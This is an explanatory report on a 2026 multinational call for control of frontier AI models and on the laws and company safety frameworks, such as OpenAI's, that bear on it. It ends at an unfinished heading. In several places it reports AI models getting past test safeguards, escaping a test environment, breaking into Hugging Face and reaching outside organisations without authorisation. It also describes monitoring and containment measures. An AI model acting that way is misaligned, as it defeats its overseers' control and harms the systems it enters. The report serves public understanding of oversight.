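# What the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models Asks of AI Companies and Governments

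## The statement: its text, its signatories and its legal force

On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by the leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission. The Call asks AI companies to test their models before release and let outside experts examine them. It asks governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region of the world has access to people who can judge these models. It also asks the members of the United Nations to consider a new international institution for AI.

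A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. Their engineers train a model on vast amounts of data and then find out what it can do, largely by testing it, rather than building in each ability separately. Much of the Call is about who should do that testing, when they should do it, and who gets to see the results.

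### How the Call came about

The Call began with warnings from inside the industry. In the second week of September Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill every human. He put the chance of this within a decade at more than ten per cent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all voiced concern about where the industry was heading.

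Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three leaders of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published by Digi.no on 16 September, also reported that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response to the AI warnings and was ready to discuss the matter at the UN General Assembly the following week.

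Støre worked on the project with Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. Some of the recruiting was done by text message. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had replied to his invitation within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, add that Carney was discussing AI regulation at about the same time with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on the French islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon off Newfoundland. Macron's government was meanwhile urging the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. So at least two efforts were under way at once, involving some of the same people.

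The date follows from the UN calendar. Heads of state and government gather in New York every September for the high-level week of the General Assembly, where sponsors can ask for more signatures in person. Støre said in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), that he would promote the matter during that week. The UN was also a natural audience because one of the three demands is a request to its members.

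### The text, clause by clause

After a sentence or two on the benefits of AI, the signatories warn that frontier models are advancing fast and could seriously endanger safety and security "if not appropriately managed". They give two reasons. The first is that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards used in testing, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories name no model, company or date, though several incidents earlier in 2026 fit this description. The second is that leading scientists and executives have warned that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks.

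The next principle, which gives the Call its title, is that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." It covers AI in general, and the signatories do not explain how much control is enough or which humans should exercise it. They add that countries must develop and use AI in line with international law, but this creates no new duty because international law already binds states. They also say that oversight must become stronger without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This condition is likely to matter to governments that suspect safety rules are a way to keep the technology for the rich.

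The signatories then "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies, without naming the initiatives, and make three numbered demands, each addressed to a different party.

The signatories ask companies to "develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". A safety protocol, which most companies call a safety framework, is a company's written set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards before it goes into use. Independent evaluation means people outside the company's control assess the model or the company's claims about it. The signatories add that these evaluators must be qualified and have "sufficient access to assess risks".

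The strongest word in the Call is "mandatory", which appears in the demand on companies. A company can make testing compulsory for its own staff, but it can drop the rule when a competitor is about to release something. Only a law can make testing compulsory for every company. Yet the signatories, nearly all of whom lead or serve in governments, did not include legislation in their demand on governments, perhaps because they took it as understood. Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, argued on the day of publication that AI needs stronger regulation, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. But the wording also allows a company to read the demand as a request for better internal rules.

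The statement next calls on governments and regional organisations (the European Union is the obvious example) to "further develop and coordinate common standards", which presupposes that some standards exist. It also calls on them to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Shared reporting could mean that companies report to governments under a common scheme, or that governments pass on to one another what companies have told them. A working system would need both, but a country could set up either one without the other.

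The last demand is that UN member states build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. "Explore" is the most cautious verb in the three demands, and the signatories propose no model, budget or treaty for the institution. Stubb went further in the press release, encouraging UN members to act so that the world would have international bodies with these powers.

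The Call does not ask for a pause, a speed limit or a ban on any kind of model, although Støre was prompted to act by executives' statements that AI development should slow down. The sponsors' own remarks leave the question of pace unsettled. Støre said that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb described three options, which the Finnish press release gives as competing, cooperating or withdrawing. The Norwegian release, quoted by NRK, has slowing development down in place of withdrawing. He chose cooperation in both versions.

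### Who signed, and who did not

The list at launch had 22 names. Finland supplied two of them, since its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed alongside Stubb, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. That leaves twenty countries:

- Eight members of the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.
- Four other countries in or bordering Europe: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye.
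- Eight from further away: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Most of the signatories are presidents or heads of government. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

The sponsors gave a figure of 20 countries on the day of the launch, but other figures soon circulated. The Dutch government put the Call on its website on 22 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the Commission. One more country may have joined overnight, since the statement was still open for endorsement. Alternatively, a count of signatories may have been mistaken for a count of countries, because the launch list has 21 people besides von der Leyen.

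Von der Leyen's signature was not that of the whole European Union, since 19 of its 27 member states were not on the launch list. France was the largest of these. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published on 23 September, described France as the conspicuous absentee and noted that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. It also sensibly warned that not signing a statement does not amount to opposing it. Macron was pursuing the subject at the Security Council that same week, and on 9 November his office, the Élysée, published a different text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

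The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea were also missing from the signatories. Their reasons very likely differed. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States rejected global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global agreement of his own.

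These absences weaken the Call more than the number of signatories strengthens it. The three companies whose leaders had alarmed Støre are all American, and Micaelsen himself said that frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. A government can still impose conditions on a foreign company that wants to sell in its market, which makes the Commission's signature important. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, whose obligations for such models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Kenya and Moldova have no comparable power over a company in California.

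### What the signatures bind anyone to do

The Call is not legally binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A document qualifies only if the states meant to bind themselves, and the best evidence of that is usually its wording. States that intend to take on obligations write that they "shall" do something, and commonly add rules on ratification and entry into force. The signatories of the Call use the verbs "welcome" and "call for" instead, and they make no commitments even when they address governments, and so in effect themselves.

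As a precaution, governments often state that a document is not legally binding. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed on 12 November 2026, includes a clause stating that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Without that clause, a reader might have taken it for a binding agreement, because it listed areas for joint work and the ministers signed two copies. The Call has no such clause and scarcely needs one, because it would be hard to mistake for a binding agreement.

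A statement by leaders, foreign or domestic, puts no legal duty on companies until a legislature or an authorised regulator turns it into a rule, so a company that ignores the Call breaks no law and risks no fine. No company signed the Call. It sets no deadline, so no government can be late in acting on it, and it includes no follow-up meeting or procedure for checking who has done what.

The statement can exert only political pressure, and its sponsors did not claim otherwise. Asked on Norwegian radio what such an appeal changes, Micaelsen conceded that the question was fair and said that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have. That modest claim is probably correct. A prime minister who has signed a demand for mandatory testing will find it harder to explain voting against such testing, and officials drafting the next text can use wording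 that twenty governments have accepted.

Because no court will have to apply the Call, its authors could leave its main terms undefined, and that may have made it easier to sign. Anyone who wants to turn it into rules has to settle at least these:

- "Frontier". The word appears in the title and the introductory paragraphs but in none of the three demands, the first of which is simply for "companies". The signatories give no threshold. Laws often use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a rough substitute.
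- "Pre-deployment". Deployment may mean release to the public, or it may mean the first use of a model by the company's own staff, which can come much earlier.
- "Qualified". A government institute, a university group and a commercial testing firm could all claim to be. The signatories do not say who decides, or whether an evaluator still counts as independent if the company pays the bill. The Finnish press release mentions independent auditing as well as evaluation, and an audit, which checks whether a company keeps to its own rules, takes different skills from testing a model.
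- "Sufficient access". This is the best specified of the vague terms, because it comes with a purpose: evaluators need whatever it takes to assess the risks. But a company worried about trade secrets and an evaluator worried about missing something will draw that line in different places, and the Call provides no referee.
- "Serious". An incident might count because people died, because money was lost, or because a model escaped its test environment and did no harm at all. A narrow definition would leave out the near misses, which are often the cheapest way to learn about a danger.
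- "Transparent". A protocol that only a regulator can read is transparent to somebody. The signatories do not say whether the public should see it too.

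## The laws and voluntary schemes already in place by 2026

The Call left "frontier" undefined, but several legislatures had already set a numerical threshold, usually based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is counted in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip carries out. California, New York and South Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union set it at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the higher threshold and just under 12 days to reach the lower.

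Legislators like to base thresholds on training computation because a company can count it and predict before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold, which nobody can do with danger. But engineers keep getting more ability out of the same computation, so a model below the threshold this year may do what only a model above it could do last year.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

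| Regime | Whom it covers | Status | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers on the EU market whose models exceed 10²⁵ operations, or which the Commission designates | Law | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
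| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Voluntary route to meeting the Act | AI Office, through the Act | None of its own | Published 10 July 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Law | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models in New York | Law | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
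| US executive order | The most advanced models; details unpublished | Voluntary | None | None | June 2026 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | Law | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (China) | Services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size | Law | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Fines under other statutes; suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 |
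| UK AI Security Institute | Companies that agree to testing | Voluntary | None | None | November 2023 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed | Promise | None | None | 21 May 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that choose to report | Promise | None; the OECD publishes the reports | None | 7 February 2025 |

### The European Union

The AI Act has one tier of rules for general-purpose models and a stricter tier for those that pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Technology's Legal Edge (2025) summarised, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took at least 10²³ operations to train, can generate language, images or video, and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must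 also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to belong in the upper tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act's text as of July 2026, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can amend the threshold as technology changes. California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only send recommendations to the Legislature.

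Providers can meet their duties by following the EU Code of Practice or by showing in another way that they comply. About 26 companies signed the Code at the start. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the other signatories have probably never trained a model near the upper threshold, so the Code's safety chapter does not apply to them.

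xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, but it must still obey the Act (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was among the original signatories, TechInformed noted, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has signed since.

Signing the Code is voluntary but carries some legal weight. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, or refusing it access to a model.

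Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Compliance Hub explains. This extension matters little for frontier models, because companies replace them within months.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from a company and access to its models, require it to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says on its help pages for the Act that technical dialogue with companies is its "first tool of choice" and that it reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

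Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

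#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative until then, but he took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

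The letters went to so many recipients that they look more like a general survey than an investigation, although they followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

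The Commission then took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this warning new in connection with specific incidents.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, spoke of requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. Euronews linked these requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that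 by 24 November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

By then, enforcement had not publicly gone beyond questions. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil-society groups urged the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Their concern is fair because checking such declarations takes people, and Agence Europe counted only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety.

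It is harder to say when the duties begin. The Act applies to a provider that places a model on the market, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began when an agent escaped from a test environment. The Commission says that the AI Office will help assess the most advanced models before they reach the EU market, but technology companies dispute that the rules apply so early, as Euronews (2026) reported in July. If the companies are right, the EU's strongest powers start at the point when testing should be finished under the Call.

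### California, New York and Washington

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about the most serious incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

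California's Attorney General enforces the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Penalties depend on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that paid for a training run that large would have duties under the law but would not face these penalties.

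New York's RAISE Act went through two versions, and many descriptions of it are out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text. The new version uses California's thresholds. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force when the leaders published the Call.

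New York goes further than California in one respect. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a statement about themselves and pay their share of costs. Privately held companies must name their main owners in the statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is registration rather than licensing, since the state does not judge the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a large developer. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may matter more in the long run, because it can write further reporting rules without new legislation.

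The federal government has been trying to override the state laws, so far without success. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The court case that Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described in October concerned Colorado's AI law, not California's or New York's.

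Congress had at least two draft AI bills before it in 2026. One, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in the House of Representatives, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither California nor New York has a similar power. Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, though she thought a federal standard had become possible.

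The federal government's own scheme is formally voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June Anthropic announced that it had to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the Department of Commerce had demanded it on national security grounds (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order*, 2026). The department used its export control powers and let the models return on 1 July.

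In October *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. That seems right, because a company that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's product will not treat the next request for early access as optional. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers.

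### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act mostly covers other matters, such as labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive fields like health care and lending. Its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet the government decree's conditions on their technology and their effect on people's lives and rights. Foreign companies with enough revenue or users must appoint a representative in the country. The highest fine is less than a senior AI researcher earns in a month, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year during which it would not normally impose fines. For now, the Act is more useful to the government for obtaining information than for deterring companies from breaking the rules.

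China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that the public in mainland China can use, whatever the size of the model. Even a very large model is exempt if its developer uses it only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, especially political content, and little of it concerns the loss of control that worried the Call's signatories. Still, the authorities can keep a service from the public until its provider has completed the assessment and filing, a power that no American state has.

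### The voluntary schemes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to hand over, and it has no power to demand one. Euronews suggested in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred it to the EU for this reason. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the institute also had experience, having tested models for more than two years before the EU acquired its powers.

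Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The signatories are more varied than those of the EU Code and include Meta, which later rejected the Code, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. The commitments have no threshold based on computation and no procedure for dealing with a company that breaks them.

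The Hiroshima framework is even less strict. In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers but does not test models to check whether they are true.

### Two companies compared

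Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $20 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it everywhere except mainland China, where the leading American developers do not offer their models.

The company is subject to the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It also counts as a large frontier developer in California and, from January 2027, in New York if it develops, deploys or operates the model there. South Korea's safety duties apply if the model meets the decree's other conditions. China's rules do not apply. The British, Seoul and Hiroshima schemes and, at least formally, the American order apply only if the company has joined them.

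The EU could fine this company up to $600 million, or about eleven days of its revenue. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company earns in less than half an hour. But if the company trains the model and uses it only internally, California's SB 53 clearly covers it, while the reach of the EU's AI Act is disputed until the model goes on sale. SB 53 applies from the start of training and requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

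Now suppose a Chinese company with revenue of $200 million trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations and posts the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, online for anyone to download. The company also runs a chatbot in China.

China's Interim Measures cover the chatbot, but publishing the weights does not in itself count as offering a service. The EU's AI Act applies even though the model is free, because its definition of a provider covers models supplied "for payment or free of charge" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*). The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This company's model is above that threshold, so the company must meet all the systemic-risk duties and appoint a representative in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, which for this company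 is €15 million.

The EU might not be able to collect the money if the company has no office, staff or bank account in Europe. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, and websites might take the files down, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made.

The laws in California, New York and South Korea do not cover this model because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the company had used four times as much computation, it would meet California's definition of a frontier developer, which applies wherever a developer is based. The company would still be too small to face the penalty. An American firm that downloads the weights and sells access to the unchanged model is not a frontier developer either, because it did not train the model. A powerful Chinese model can therefore be sold in San Francisco without any company there having to publish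 a safety framework for it.

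## Transparent safety protocols

Most of the leading AI companies already have a safety framework, which is the first thing the Call asks for. In a safety framework, a company promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they tend to include conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, though the details differ from company to company.

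### One risk, from threshold to safeguard

OpenAI sets out its framework in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, contains the company's own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is for regulators, and serves as the company's published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document on 28 May and said that the older one remained the foundation. Cyberattacks are the best risk to follow through both documents, because an OpenAI model reached the highest threshold for them in 2026.

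The company first names the risks it considers severe. The governance framework lists four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. California's law uses the same figures but counts serious injuries along with deaths. The framework does not cover a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice.

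The capability thresholds come next, and they describe what a model could do, whether or not anyone has yet done it. Cyberattacks have three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives help that people could find publicly, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* calls a very similar threshold Critical and a lower one High.

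OpenAI then tests the model, starting with evaluations that are easy to repeat. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. After a high score, the company therefore looks for further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to draw out more. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

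On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

Each threshold requires safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This is sensible because a model that can break into well-defended systems is already dangerous on its developer's own servers, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown a month earlier. For Astra, OpenAI tightened the security of its research environments, strengthened its defences against misuse by customers and expanded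 its monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

OpenAI decides internally whether to release a model. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. If OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, it records why and the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold.

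Finally, the company revises the document. OpenAI promises to assess the governance framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It can also revise the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2025) called a "living document" in a progress report on its Seoul commitments. In August 2026, with Astra close to the top threshold, the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. There is an innocent explanation for the timing, since OpenAI had written the rules for Critical models before it had such a model, but the company was still changing its rules just as the strictest of them began to apply.

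The rest of the governance framework is less developed than the part on cyberattacks. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring how people use a model after release. It does have tiers for loss of control, the risk that gave the Call its title, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself.

### Safety cases

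If tests fail to reveal a dangerous ability, a company that relies on thresholds carries on as though the ability did not exist. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable before going ahead. Nuclear power and other industries where accidents can kill many people already work this way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing as much of the work as possible before the final training run, when there is less pressure to release the model.

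On 28 September 2026, a week after the Call, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines on the subject. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

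By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. The paper also describes some measures that could support a safety case. For example, OpenAI could use them to argue that a model in training cannot do serious harm outside the laboratory. One part of the argument would be that the model has no live internet access, and the evidence would include the fact that OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the containment and have not found a way out. Another part would be that staff can stop the model in time if containment fails, because a central system can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order. A critic could then challenge a particular step, for example by asking what a model could do in 35 seconds.

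OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the record of thousands of similar pumps, but each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had. A company that approves its own safety case may also miss the same gaps it overlooked when writing it.

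### Who may read what

"Transparent" can mean that a company publishes its safety protocol, discloses it to a regulator, or lets outsiders check whether it accurately describes what the company does. A company can do any one of these without the others. Publication lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare promises, but published protocols tend to omit details that would help an attacker. A regulator can read those details, but the public then has to trust the regulator. Checking requires access to models, records and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) describes a pilot scheme under which four outside groups began to receive such access at the company.

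The existing rules deal mainly with publication and disclosure. The main differences are these:

| | What the company writes | Who reads it | What it may leave out | When it changes the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A framework, and a report on each systemic-risk model | The AI Office reads both; the public gets summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires; from the summaries, also sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Assessment every year; changes explained in a log; new version to the AI Office within five business days |
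| SB 53 | A framework on ten topics, and a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Everyone | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or whose publication would break the law | Review every year; material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | The same, but the framework must go into detail | Everyone | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
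| Seoul commitments | A framework | Everyone, with more detail for trusted bodies such as the home government | Anything that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit | Public updates with reasons; no deadline |

Under the EU Code, the framework sets out the general method and the model report applies it to one model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, which makes it similar to a safety case. Companies must send it to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, but can take up to 15 more business days for the full version if they send an interim one. They must also update it when they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. OpenAI considers every six months whether an update is due for its most capable models, but sees no need for one if, for instance, it plans to release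 a more capable model within a month. That exception could apply often at the pace of model releases in 2026.

SB 53 requires more disclosure to the public. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish their whole framework, apart from permitted redactions. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model internally. For each new model, the transparency report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A company that redacts anything must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

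California requires less public disclosure about internal use. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the public has no right to see these summaries. The public can read a developer's rules for models that only its staff use, but not the assessments made under those rules.

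New York copied most of this in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Act lists the same ten topics, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California asks how it "approaches" them. A company also needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its summaries of internal risks. These small changes make it harder to comply with a vague document.

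### How good the frameworks are, and whether companies keep to them

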